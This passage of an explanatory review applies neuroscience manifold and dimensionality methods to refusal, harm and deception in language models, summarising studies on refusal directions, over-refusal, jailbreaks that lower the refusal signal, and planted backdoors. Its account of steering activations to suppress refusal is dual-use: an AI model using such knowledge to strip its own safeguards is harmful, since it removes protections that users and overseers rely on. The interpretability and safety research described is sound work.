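# Neural manifold methods from neuroscience applied to refusal, deception and harm in language models

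## Neural populations, manifolds and the activations of a language model

Neural population geometry is the study of how large groups of neurons jointly represent things. Researchers treat the activity of a whole group at one moment as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and they describe the shapes these points form while an animal sees, remembers or moves. A large language model also computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that researchers can treat as points in a space. Some studies use these points to examine whether a model refuses a request, whether it deceives and how it represents harm, all of which matter for safety. This work raises the questions of which of the neuroscientists' measurements carry over to a language model and what researchers can infer from a shape in its activations about what the model will do.

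### From single neurons to populations

Classical neurophysiologists recorded one neuron at a time while an animal did a task, and plotted the neuron's firing rate against some feature of the stimulus or the movement. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), in *The geometry of cognition*, give two reasons why the field moved on from this approach. First, with better equipment, electrodes can now sample hundreds or thousands of neurons at once. Second, many neurons in higher brain areas have *mixed selectivity*, meaning that their firing depends on a combination of task variables that can change within a single trial. A plot for one such neuron is hard to read, even where the pattern across the population is orderly.

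One example is the motor cortex, which controls voluntary movement. As a monkey reaches for an object, each instant yields a list of firing rates, one per recorded neuron. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and the whole reach traces a path through that space. In *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors*, Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2018) implanted 96-electrode arrays in the hand area of the motor cortex of three macaques. They recorded between 45 and 91 neural units per session during wrist movements and during reaching and grasping. The average was 66 units, so the path could vary along 66 dimensions, but 12 dimensions accounted for about 73% of the variance. Earlier studies of reaching had reported similar numbers.

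The activity of individual motor cortex units in one task correlated only weakly with their activity in another (0.15 on average among the wrist tasks, 0.11 between the grasping tasks). The 12-dimensional spaces fitted to each task aligned much better. When Gallego and colleagues applied the space fitted to one task to data from another, it captured on average 83% as much variance as the second task's own space did. The researchers chose to use 12 dimensions, but the alignment held for any number from 8 to 15. A quarter of the variance lay outside the 12 dimensions.

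*Estimating the dimensionality of the manifold underlying multi-electrode neural recordings* points to redundancy as one reason neural activity has so few dimensions. Tens of millions of neurons in the motor cortex control at most hundreds of muscles, so many of them must vary together. The wiring between neurons probably constrains their activity as well.

Neuroscientists call the region that population activity occupies a *neural manifold*. In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat at close range, as the surface of the Earth does. Chung and Abbott (2021) acknowledge in *Neural population geometry* that noisy, thinly sampled neural data often don't meet this definition. They use the word for lines, surfaces, trajectories, flat subspaces and clouds of points. Bayones and colleagues use it more narrowly. They call a few dimensions found by a linear method a "subspace", and reserve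 "manifold" for a geometry that recurs across sessions or animals, has a curvature or topology that a linear projection misses, and demonstrably limits what the population can do. The broad sense is more common, so a reported "manifold" may be only a flat region of few dimensions.

The shape of the region matters because the arrangement of activity limits what downstream networks can read out of it, as *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out. The simplest case is *linear separability*. If a flat boundary divides the responses to dogs from the responses to cats, a downstream neuron that only weights and sums its inputs can tell the two apart. If the boundary has to bend, telling them apart takes a more complex computation.

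### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer has two parts: an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called the connection between layers the *residual stream*. Each part of a layer applies a linear map to the current vector to get its input, then adds its output back to the vector. At any depth, therefore, the residual stream at a given token is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. This vector has hundreds of components in small models and can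 have tens of thousands in large ones.

The vector at one token and one layer is an *activation*, and the space whose axes are its components is *activation space*. In the comparison with the brain, a component of the activation corresponds to a recorded neuron, and a prompt corresponds to a stimulus. Time has two counterparts, one of which is token position, since a model takes in a text in order. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach, which long predates transformers, to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 plotted the path of a small recurrent network's internal state as the network processed a sentence word by word.

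Depth is the other counterpart of time. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) followed the residual stream at the last token of a text through the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta. They recorded the stream's 4,096 components before each of the two steps in every layer, which gave a path of 64 points. They called the components "units" rather than neurons, with good reason. Every layer reads and writes through linear maps, so one could rotate the whole space, adjust the maps to match, and get a model that behaves identically. The individual axes therefore have no special standing in principle, which is one of several ways in which the analogy with the brain is loose.

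### Principal component analysis

Gallego and colleagues found their 12 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), the most common tool for finding a small space inside a large one. For example, suppose that the firing rates of two neurons, A and B, each have a variance of 5 over many moments, and that they tend to rise and fall together, with a covariance of 4. On a plot with A along one axis and B along the other, the points form a cigar lying on the diagonal. PCA rotates the axes so that the first runs along the cigar and the second across it. The variance is now 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The total is still 10, but 90% of it lies on the first axis, so a single number (roughly, how active the pair is) describes most of the variation in both firing rates.

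PCA works the same way with 66 neurons or 4,096 components. It finds the direction in which the points spread most, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the variances along them are its eigenvalues.

PCA fits only flat spaces. Bayones and colleagues describe recordings in which population activity forms a ring while an animal holds a location in memory. PCA needs two dimensions to represent the ring, although a single angle specifies each point on it. Chung and Abbott note that, in general, PCA finds the larger space containing a curved surface, but finding the surface itself requires nonlinear methods.

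A second limitation is that PCA ranks directions only by variance, and the largest source of variance may be unrelated to the research question. In one set of prefrontal recordings that Bayones and colleagues discuss, the leading component mostly tracked time within a trial, regardless of what the animal was remembering. The leading components of a language model's activations might likewise track the length or topic of a prompt, while the difference between refused and accepted requests might lie along a direction with little variance.

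### Contrast sets, probes and steering

To look for one property in particular, a researcher needs labelled examples. A *contrast set* is two groups of prompts meant to differ only in the property under study, such as requests for help with a burglary and requests for help with a broken lock. The researcher runs both groups through the model, collects the activations at a chosen layer and token, averages each group, and subtracts:

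$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result, $v$, is the *mean-difference direction*. Projecting the activation of a new prompt onto $v$ gives a score for how far it lies toward the harmful side. This method assumes that the two sets of prompts differ only in harmfulness. If the harmful prompts are also longer or blunter in tone, $v$ will include those differences too, and the subtraction gives no way to detect them.

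A *probe* is a classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read a property off the activations. It also yields a direction, but training tunes that direction to separate the two groups, so it may differ from the line between their averages. According to Barez and colleagues, probes became popular among language researchers between 2016 and 2019 as a way to test whether a layer contained information such as syntactic categories or sentence length. They also urge caution in interpreting a positive result, because a probe can detect information that plays no part in the model's output.

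*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of how well a score separates two groups. It is the probability that the score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, and the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Neuroscientists use the same measure for how well one neuron's firing rate predicts an animal's choice. AUROC doesn't account for how common positives are, so when harmful requests are rare, a detector with an excellent AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms.

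*Steering* tests whether a direction affects the model's behaviour, which probes leave open. The researcher changes the activations while the model runs, for instance by adding a multiple of $v$ at some layer, and watches whether the behaviour changes. In a well-known example, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that models given 100 harmless instructions began to refuse them when a "refusal direction" was added to the residual stream. One of these instructions asked for three benefits of yoga for physical health. Neuroscientists can rarely intervene so precisely. But the method assumes that the property lies along a straight line. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of a truthfulness vector made by subtracting the average activation of false statements from that of true ones.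 If truthfulness has a more complicated geometry than a line, adding this vector may do nothing or make the output incoherent.

Most attempts to apply population geometry to language models use PCA, the mean difference and AUROC, along with more specialised measurements, each with its own formula.

### Deception, refusal and harm

*Deception* here means stating something the model represents as false. A model that says Sydney is the capital of Australia is deceptive if its activations mark the statement as false, and mistaken if they don't. This definition is broad enough to include a model that recites a falsehood because the user asked for one. It is also hard to apply, because the researcher needs separate evidence of what the model represents as false, such as a correct answer to the same question in a neutral setting.

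*Refusal* means declining a request, and *over-refusal* means declining a harmless one. Researchers often measure refusal crudely. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This rule counts replies that apologise and then comply, but misses those that politely change the subject. The paper therefore adds a second score, for which another model, Llama Guard 2, classifies each reply as safe or unsafe.

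The *representation of harm* is whatever in the activations distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, whether or not the model acts on it. In an ordinary contrast set, harmfulness is confounded with refusal, because a well-trained chatbot refuses most of the harmful prompts and answers most of the harmless ones. A direction that separates the two groups could therefore represent either property.

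Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it accepted and harmless ones it refused. They compared the activations for these requests with those for correctly handled requests at two token positions. At the last token of the user's instruction, the mistakes tended to group by harmfulness, so an accepted harmful request lay nearer to the other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting markers that close the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. A model can therefore have separate internal signals for harmfulness and refusal. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, seem to work by lowering the refusal signal while the harm signal stays high.

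Zhao and colleagues then steered the model as it answered a question about harm. They followed each harmless request with the question of whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", which they took to mean that the model's assessment of harm had not changed. This second inference is less certain. In an online exchange about the work, Zhao and colleagues agreed that the refusal direction may act in a shallow way, by directly eliciting words of refusal such as "No". If so, steering along it would hide any change in the assessment. The experiment does establish that the two directions have different effects.

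*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), a later study of a multilingual model, reports a similar result. The change in the residual stream that accompanies a refusal is nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle). Almost any two directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are close to perpendicular, so this rules out a single shared direction but tells us little else about how the two are related. The change is also much larger in late layers (81.7 at layer 18) than in early ones (2.2 at layer 4), and the paper concludes that the model detects harm in its middle layers and writes the refusal late. Some of this increase across layers may have nothing to do with refusal, since Fernando and Guitchounts saw activations in Llama 3.1 8B grow with depth on ordinary encyclopedia text.

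## How many dimensions refusal occupies

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in activation space mediates refusal across a range of chat models. Later estimates range from one dimension to more than five. Much of the disagreement comes from researchers counting different things. They may count the dimensions over which activations vary when a model refuses, those that safety training changed, or those needed to control refusal, and these counts can differ.

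### Measures of dimensionality

The usual measures of dimensionality start from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, which are the variances along the principal components. The strictest count is the rank of the matrix, the number of eigenvalues above zero. Noise makes almost every eigenvalue slightly positive, so the rank of real data is usually the maximum possible and not very informative. Researchers therefore use softer counts.

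The *participation ratio* is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If $D$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is exactly $D$. A tiny extra eigenvalue raises the rank by one but barely changes the ratio. *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* (2015) applies the same measure to neurons in the taste cortex of alert rats, using the algebraically identical form of one divided by the sum of the squared shares of variance.

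Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed an alternative in 2007 based on entropy, which measures how evenly a total is spread. They divide each singular value of a matrix by the sum of all of them and take the exponential of the entropy of the resulting shares. For a covariance matrix the singular values are the eigenvalues, so the *effective rank* is

$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

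It ranges from 1, when all the variance lies along one direction, to the ordinary rank, when every direction with nonzero variance has the same amount.

The simplest measure is the number of leading components that together reach some share of the variance, often 80%:

$$n_{80} = \min\left\{n : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i} \geq 0.8\right\}$$

For example, five eigenvalues of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 sum to 8, and their squares sum to 20, so the participation ratio is 64/20 = 3.2. The shares of variance are one half for the first and one eighth for each of the others, which gives an entropy of ln 4 and an effective rank of 4. The first three components hold 75% of the variance and the first four hold 87.5%, so $n_{80}$ is also 4. The participation ratio is lowest because squaring gives the large eigenvalue more weight.

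The measures usually give similar answers. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the participation ratio is 10, for example, the ten leading components typically explain 70–80% of the variance. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* gives 80% as a rule of thumb. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, a study of people controlling a computer through implanted electrodes, uses both $n_{80}$ and the participation ratio to check that its results don't depend on the choice of measure.

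Researchers use the names of these measures inconsistently. Some use "effective rank" for a threshold count like $n_{80}$. Even Roy and Vetterli's own formula gives different results depending on which matrix it is applied to. The singular values of the centred activation matrix are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues. In the example above, they are in the ratio 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, which gives an effective rank of about 4.8, compared with 4 from the covariance eigenvalues.

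All of these measures also depend on sample size. Chun and colleagues show that with $P$ stimuli and $Q$ recorded neurons, the participation ratio computed from the sample follows, on average,

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{sample}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}}$$

They derive this for large samples in which every stimulus and every neuron has a response of similar overall size. Neuroscientists record only some of an animal's neurons, but researchers with access to a language model can read every component of an activation, so only the number of prompts limits their estimate. If the true number of dimensions is 50, the estimate is about 40 with 200 prompts and about 25 with 50 prompts. The bias arises because the usual calculation includes products that pair a prompt with itself. Chun and colleagues' corrected estimator leaves those products out,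 and its value on activations from a large language model stayed the same as they varied the sample size. Refusal studies often use small samples, so comparing their uncorrected counts is risky unless the samples are about the same size.

### Variance and control

Suppose a model's activations have the five eigenvalues above and also vary along a sixth direction, with every harmful request at +0.1 and every harmless one at −0.1. If there are equal numbers of each, the variance along this direction is 0.01. Adding it raises the participation ratio only from 3.20 to 3.21 and leaves $n_{80}$ at 4. Yet the sixth direction separates the two kinds of request perfectly, and it controls refusal if later layers use it to determine whether the model refuses.

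In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model to refuse and computed the principal components of its activations, which are the directions of greatest variance. Even the best of these components failed to predict whether the model would refuse a prompt, but a direction fitted to labelled examples of refusal and compliance predicted it accurately in the later layers.

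So no measure of variance, however well corrected, can reveal how many directions control refusal. That takes a causal test such as steering.

### The spread of over-refusals

Variance is still useful for comparing groups of prompts. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared over-refusal with the refusal of harmful requests using $n_{80}$, the number of components needed to reach 80% of the variance in activations. They gave Llama 3.1 8B ordinary language tasks, such as translation and sentiment analysis, on texts that ranged from bland to alarming. Labelling the sentiment of a violent sentence is harmless, so they counted a refusal to do it as an over-refusal. Through the middle layers, $n_{80}$ was substantially higher for over-refused prompts than for refused harmful prompts.

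Sample size doesn't explain the difference. The comparison uses 48 over-refusals and a stated total of 75 harmful refusals, although the counts by task add up to 104. A smaller sample lowers the estimate, so the imbalance would make the difference look smaller.

A more serious problem is that $n_{80}$ reflects all the variation among the refused prompts, including their subject, wording and task. Maskey and colleagues found that prompts group more strongly by task than by whether they were over-refused. They used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to +1 and is high when points lie much closer to their own group than to any other. At layer 12 the score for grouping by task reached 0.45, while the score for separating over-refused from answered prompts within a task never exceeded 0.17. An over-refused translation request lies among the answered translation requests, slightly displaced.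 The extra components may therefore reflect the variety of the texts more than refusal.

Another of their analyses avoids much of this problem. They computed a separate refusal direction for each task and asked how much of the resulting set of directions a single best direction could capture:

| Model | Harmful refusals | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
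| Gemma 3 4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

In all three models, one direction summarises harmful refusals better than over-refusals, but the gap is large only on Llama. Maskey and colleagues therefore treat their over-refusal result as established on Llama and weaker elsewhere. In a causal test on Llama, intervening on the direction shared by harmful refusals lowered the rate of harmful refusal by 45 percentage points and the rate of over-refusal by 30, which is consistent with the geometry. The two behaviours overlap, but on Llama over-refusal depends more on the task.

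### What safety training changes

Pan and colleagues avoided the variety of prompts in a different way, by comparing each activation with itself before and after training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse a range of jailbreaks, recorded the activations at the first token of the reply, and fitted a linear map from the old activations to the new:

$$x_{\text{after}} \approx W x_{\text{before}} + b$$

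If training had not changed the activations, $W$ would be the identity matrix $I$. The matrix $W - I$ therefore describes how training changed them, and its singular values $\sigma_i$ give the size of the change along perpendicular directions. Pan and colleagues' "effective rank" is the number of these directions needed to account for a chosen share of $\sum_i \sigma_i^2$. It is a threshold count, like $n_{80}$, and differs from Roy and Vetterli's entropy formula.

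Pan and colleagues trained the model in two ways. With supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies, the effective rank was 1 in each of the first ten layers, whatever threshold they chose. It then rose to a peak around layer 20 and fell back to 1 at the last layer. With direct preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, the rank kept rising to the last layer. They suspect that the paired data led to more varied outputs.

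A rank of 1 in the early layers can result from either one strong new direction or a barely detectable change, because the measure uses only the relative sizes of the singular values. Pan and colleagues favour the second interpretation, that training neither introduced nor strengthened directions in those layers.

In the middle layers, the smaller directions had distinct roles. Pan and colleagues traced which words in the prompt contributed to each direction. At layer 14, they linked the largest direction to harmful subject matter, the second to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical", and the fifth to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-playing jailbreaks. They also estimated how much each contributed to the largest direction at layer 25. The largest layer-14 direction scored 0.52, and the fifth and sixth scored about 0.09 each. The second scored −0.11, so a hypothetical framing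 made refusal less likely.

Causal tests supported this account. The model's refusal of one family of jailbreaks depended on the sixth direction at layer 14, while its handling of other families did not. All the refusal the model learned in this training depended on the largest direction at layer 25. Training seems to have changed several directions in the middle of the network, most of them minor, which feed into a single dominant direction in later layers.

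The method can only detect what this round of training changed. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct could already recognise and refuse many harmful requests, and if training did not change a direction it used for this, that direction is absent from $W - I$. Pan and colleagues expect the effective rank to grow with larger models and more varied training data.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) pose the most direct challenge to the single-direction account of refusal in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They count a direction as a refusal direction if it passes two causal tests. Strengthening an activation's component along the direction must make refusal steadily more likely, and removing that component must make refusal of harmful requests less likely without disturbing the answers to harmless ones. They searched for such directions by optimisation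 rather than by averaging activations, starting from a random vector and adjusting it until it met these conditions.

They then looked for whole regions of such directions. A *concept cone* with perpendicular unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ as its edges is the set

$$\left\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i : \lambda_i \geq 0\right\}$$

excluding zero, where the $\lambda_i$ are now weights and not eigenvalues. In two dimensions it is the quarter of a plane between two arrows at right angles. The weights can't be negative, because reversing a direction that promotes refusal would tend to work against it. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised the edges so that every direction inside the cone would count as a refusal direction, and tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it.

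Every model tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, had cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions. In cones with more dimensions, more of the sampled directions had little effect. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones, perhaps because their residual streams are wider (5,120 components in the 14-billion-parameter model, 1,536 in the smallest). In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of adding dimensions levelled off at four.

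A five-dimensional cone of directions that promote refusal doesn't establish that refusal has several mechanisms, because a mechanism that uses only one direction could also produce such a cone. Suppose that later layers determine refusal from one weighted sum of the activation's components, $w \cdot x$. Adding any vector at less than a right angle to $w$ raises this sum. Five dimensions can hold five perpendicular vectors that each have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ with $w$, and every direction in the cone between them would promote refusal. The effect would be weakest at the cone's edges, and it would weaken further in cones of more dimensions, because the cosine at the edges of an $N$-dimensional cone is $1/\sqrt{N}$. Wollschläger and colleagues did see the edges of their cones degrade first.

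They accordingly asked whether different refusal directions act independently. It is tempting to assume that perpendicular ones do. If unit vectors $r$ and $v$ are at right angles, removing the component along $v$ from an activation leaves the component along $r$ untouched:

$$r \cdot \left(x - (v \cdot x)v\right) = r \cdot x$$

But this holds only at the layer where the change is made. Suppose an activation has a component of 2 along $v$ and 1 along $r$, and the next layer increases the component along $r$ by the amount that the component along $v$ exceeds 1. Normally the component along $r$ grows to 2. If a researcher sets the component along $v$ to zero, the next layer adds nothing and the component along $r$ stays at 1. The change along $v$ has left the component along $r$ at half its normal value a layer later, even though the two directions are perpendicular.

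Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interaction in real models. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the mean-difference direction and tracked both through every layer on 128 harmful instructions. Intervening on either one weakened the other in the later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, *representational independence*. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer considered.

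Adding this condition to the optimisation produced several refusal directions that were nearly independent of the mean-difference direction and of one another. Each new direction had a weaker effect than the last, either because the model has few such directions or because each extra constraint makes the search harder. In Gemma 2 2B, acting on several at once had a greater effect than acting on one, and with four or more the effect exceeded that of the mean-difference direction. Their near-independence is better evidence for multiple mechanisms than the cones are, because imperfect copies of one underlying direction would probably interact.

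Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all the directions towards the same target replies, which they had generated by intervening on the mean-difference direction. The search therefore favoured directions that reproduced the effects of the one already known. They partly acknowledge this weakness. The search could have missed mechanisms that lead to a different style of refusal, so the number of directions it found is not a count of all those in the model.

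### Steering dimensionality

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, changed the question from how many directions can influence refusal to how many are enough. The *steering dimensionality* of a behaviour is the smallest number of directions with which a researcher can reliably both induce and suppress it. Let $S(k)$ be the success rate with $k$ directions, where a reply counts as a success only if it changes in the intended way and remains coherent. A behaviour has steering dimensionality $t$ if

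$$S(k+1) \geq S(k) \text{ for } k < t, \qquad S(k) \approx S(t) \text{ for } k \geq t$$

and if this holds both for inducing the behaviour and for suppressing it. In other words, control improves up to $t$ directions and then levels off. Success rates of 40%, 65%, 90% and 91% with one, two, three and five directions would give $t = 3$. Levelling off isn't enough by itself, since rates that stay near 10% are also flat. The control must be reliable as well.

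Wang and colleagues studied two kinds of refusal in Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. For refusal that results from safety training, they used 200 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. For refusal in general contexts, such as when a user has told the model to refuse everything, they used 200 pairs of replies to harmless questions, with one refusal and one compliant reply in each pair. For each kind, they subtracted the activations within each pair at the last token and extracted subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions from the 200 differences.

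The subspaces were extracted in three ways. K-means groups similar differences and uses each group's average, so with one group it gives the mean-difference direction. Singular value decomposition (SVD) takes the leading directions of the raw differences. Principal component analysis (PCA) does the same after subtracting the average difference.

For refusal from safety training, one direction was enough to induce refusal of harmless requests and suppress refusal of harmful ones. Adding directions brought little or no improvement. On Qwen, K-means, SVD and PCA all produced a direction that worked, which fits Wollschläger and colleagues' finding that more than one direction can control refusal. On Llama, K-means and SVD worked but PCA didn't. A likely reason is that PCA first subtracts the average difference, which is what distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. It then ranks directions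 by how much the remaining differences vary from pair to pair, and the directions that vary most may not control refusal.

For refusal in general contexts, even five dimensions failed on both models. On Llama, success at inducing refusal largely levelled off after three dimensions with K-means, and attempts to suppress refusal were ineffective. On Qwen, the intervention changed whether the model refused but also made many replies incoherent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the directions on Qwen are entangled with more general abilities, and they conclude that general refusal has a much richer geometry than refusal from safety training.

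The results support a weaker conclusion. Wang and colleagues tested suppression in four settings, including plain harmful requests with no added instruction. On Llama, the five general-refusal dimensions also failed on these plain requests, where a single direction from the other contrast set succeeds. The failure must therefore come from the directions, not from the number of dimensions this refusal needs. The five dimensions were extracted by comparing finished replies, whereas the single direction came from comparing requests the model had yet to answer. Directions from finished replies may capture what a written refusal looks like but miss what leads the model to refuse. A fairer test would extract directions from prompts with and without an instruction to refuse, before any reply.

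The experiments show that the two kinds of refusal differ. The directions from safety training did little to suppress refusals that the model had been told to make. Similarly, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, studied eleven categories of refusal and found that refusals unrelated to safety partly survived the removal of the safety direction. Refusing on instruction may draw on the model's general ability to follow instructions, which would also explain why interfering with such refusals damaged Qwen's replies.

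The finding that safety refusal occupies one dimension is also limited by the small sample. Each setting used 50 prompts, with three replies sampled per prompt. At a success rate of 90%, the standard error could be as large as 4 percentage points, so the levelling off after one dimension doesn't rule out small contributions from others.

### Evidence from backdoor removal

A study of backdoors suggests that these contributions exist. Backdoors are behaviours that an attacker plants during training and that appear only when the prompt contains a hidden trigger. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) reports that a single direction largely captures a backdoor, and that editing the model's weights to remove this direction disables the backdoor. But the direction overlapped with directions involved in refusal, so removing it also made the model less safe.

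This side effect can be used to test the one-direction account. If one direction carried all of refusal, protecting it during the edit should protect the model's safety. Kim and colleagues tried this on Gemma 3 4B with one type of backdoor. With no protection, the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully rose by 14.0 percentage points. Protecting the main refusal direction reduced the rise only to 11.6 points. Protecting four directions reduced it to 7.1 points, and to 5.8 when they also edited the layers in sequence and corrected for drift. The four were the mean difference between refusing and compliant replies to harmful requests, and the three leading directions of the remaining variation across pairs of replies.

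The extra three directions therefore contributed more to safety than the main one. These numbers come from one attack on one model. They don't imply that refusal has four dimensions, since some damage remained even with four protected. Kim and colleagues also took their main direction from replies instead of requests, so it may not match the one Wang and colleagues found sufficient. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that everything relevant to refusal lies along a single direction.

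### Reconciling the counts

Most of the conflict disappears when the three questions are considered separately. The available counts of how many dimensions activations vary along describe the prompts at least as much as the refusals. They support a comparison between over-refusal and refusal of harmful requests on Llama, but they don't show how many dimensions refusal itself has. In one Llama model, training changed one dominant direction and several smaller ones, and the number depends on the layer and the training method. In the models tested so far, one direction is enough to control refusal that results from safety training.

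The finding that one direction is sufficient to control refusal is compatible with cones and with the backdoor result, because other directions can also be involved. Pan and colleagues' account suggests how this could work. If several signals in the middle layers (harmful subject matter, a suspicious framing, signs of a known jailbreak) feed into one dominant direction later, then acting on that direction changes the outcome for most prompts, whichever signal led to the refusal. Preserving refusal when someone edits the model for another reason is harder, because the edit has to leave every one of those signals intact, and protecting the dominant direction alone may not be enough.

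It is unresolved whether Wollschläger and colleagues' independent directions are separate mechanisms that the model uses, or additional ways of pushing it towards or away from refusal that matter little in normal operation. Their experiments showed that changing a prompt's wording can weaken one of these directions, so ordinary inputs can affect it, but this doesn't establish how much the model relies on it. The number of dimensions behind instructed refusal is also unknown, because the failure of five poorly chosen directions doesn't set a lower limit.

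## Comparing kinds of refusal by representational similarity

A chatbot may decline a request because answering would be dangerous, because the question lacks a detail, or because it can't look at a picture. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), a standard method in neuroscience, can measure how closely these refusals resemble one another inside the model, which counting dimensions doesn't reveal. RSA can also compare two systems that share only the stimuli they receive.

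### Tables of distances

*Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) describes a method, RSA, for testing computer models of the brain against recordings of brain activity. Nobody knew which unit of a model should correspond to which neuron or voxel (a small block of tissue in a brain scan), so RSA compares distances within each system instead. The researcher presents the same stimuli to both systems and, for each system, makes a table of the distances between its responses to every pair of stimuli, called a *representational dissimilarity matrix*. The researcher then correlates the two tables.

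*Representational maps in the brain* describes a well-known application, in which researchers showed pictures of objects to people in a scanner and recorded from single neurons in monkeys. Voxels and neurons can't be paired up, so the researchers made a table for each species of the distances between the same 92 pictures. The tables matched closely, according to *Object representations match closely between man and monkey*, a summary from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge. The researchers could also find the pictures on which the species differed, by taking each picture's 91 distances to the others and correlating them between species.

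The same procedure works for two language models. Suppose both receive four prompts: two weapons requests (W1 and W2), a request for a neighbour's medical records (P) and a question about cooking rice (C). The distances below are invented.

| Pair | Distance in model A | Rank | Distance in model B | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 and W2 | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| W1 and P | 0.5 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| W2 and P | 0.6 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
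| P and C | 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| W1 and C | 0.9 | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| W2 and C | 1.0 | 6 | 12 | 6 |

The ranks differ by one for two of the six pairs and agree for the rest. Spearman's rank correlation is therefore

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.94$$

where $d$ is the difference between a pair's two ranks and $n$ is the number of pairs. Both models place the weapons requests close together and the cooking question far from everything else. It doesn't matter that their distances are on different scales or that their activations may have different numbers of components. Rotating either activation space would also leave the distances unchanged, which suits language models, since their individual axes have no special standing. And there is no map between the models to fit.

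A correlation of 0.94 from four prompts is weak evidence, however. Each prompt contributes to three of the six distances, so the distances aren't independent. Researchers usually allow for this by shuffling the prompts in one table and counting how often the shuffled table matches the other at least as well. Four prompts have only 24 possible orders, so even a perfect match would occur by chance at least one time in 24.

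Machine-learning researchers often use a close relative of RSA, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which starts from similarities instead of distances. In the simplest version, the researcher subtracts a model's average activation from each of its activations and takes the dot product of every pair, which gives one table per model. CKA is the cosine between two models' tables, with each table treated as a long list of numbers. It equals 1 if one model's activations are a rotated and rescaled copy of the other's. Because CKA uses the dot products themselves and not their ranks, a few prompts with unusually large activations can dominate it. *ReSi* (2024) compares 24 similarity measures on six tests, but only for last-layer representations, and most refusal studies look at earlier layers.

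### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues compared their eleven categories of refusal using prompts from four public datasets. Their method resembles the first half of RSA. Seven categories concern objectionable content, such as hate speech, help with crimes and professional advice that the model isn't qualified to give. The other four cover requests the model can't properly fulfill because they treat it as a person, are incomplete, are ambiguous, or require abilities it lacks.

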